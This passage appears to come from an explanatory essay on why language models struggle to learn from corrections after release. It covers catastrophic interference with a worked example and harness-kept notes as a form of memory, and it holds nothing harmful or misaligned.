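A language model's weights normally stay fixed after its release, so a correction affects it only while the correction is in its input, whereas a human designer usually applies corrections to one chart when drawing the next. Mollick had to tell Fable 5.2 that its course website was dull and that the next version of the site was childish. The model fixed each problem in minutes but had not identified either one itself.

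Developers could keep training a model on its users' corrections, but new learning can damage old learning. In the example of Rose and June, teaching the network that June did not win requires bringing her output down from 0.75 to 0, so training lowers the weights from her four active units by 0.1875 each. Three of those weights also serve Rose, who did win, and her output drops from 1 to about 0.44.

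The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated this effect, now called catastrophic interference, in 1989 with a network that learned simple sums and then lost them while learning new ones. Training on old and new examples together largely prevents it, and in this case alternating between Rose and June would eventually get both right. But a company would have to repeat a lot of old training each time a model learned something new.

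Developers therefore rely mainly on notes that the harness saves and returns to the model. These can help greatly, as GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed, but they seem less useful for physical skills. The language models controlling a simulated humanoid kept notes from their practice and still hardly ever loaded a dish. Extra training, which changes the weights, clearly improved the robot in the Mercedes trial. The robots and jobs were different, so this is only a hint that some skills have to be trained into the weights.

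In 2022 Marcus said that AI would need models of a changing world, kept in a long-term memory that stores and retrieves them dependably. The evidence supports his explanation of this weakness as well as his claim that it exists. Language models had no built-in place to keep new experience safely, and they improved when people gave them one. A file of notes resembles the separate records he asked for in 2001, since adding a line about June leaves the line about Rose unchanged. But the notes can be ordinary sentences, and a model can learn to write them in training, so their success doesn't show that the memory must be innate or use a special symbolic code. The model also has to select what is worth writing down, and Fable 5.2 would not have made a note about a dull website that it treated as finished.
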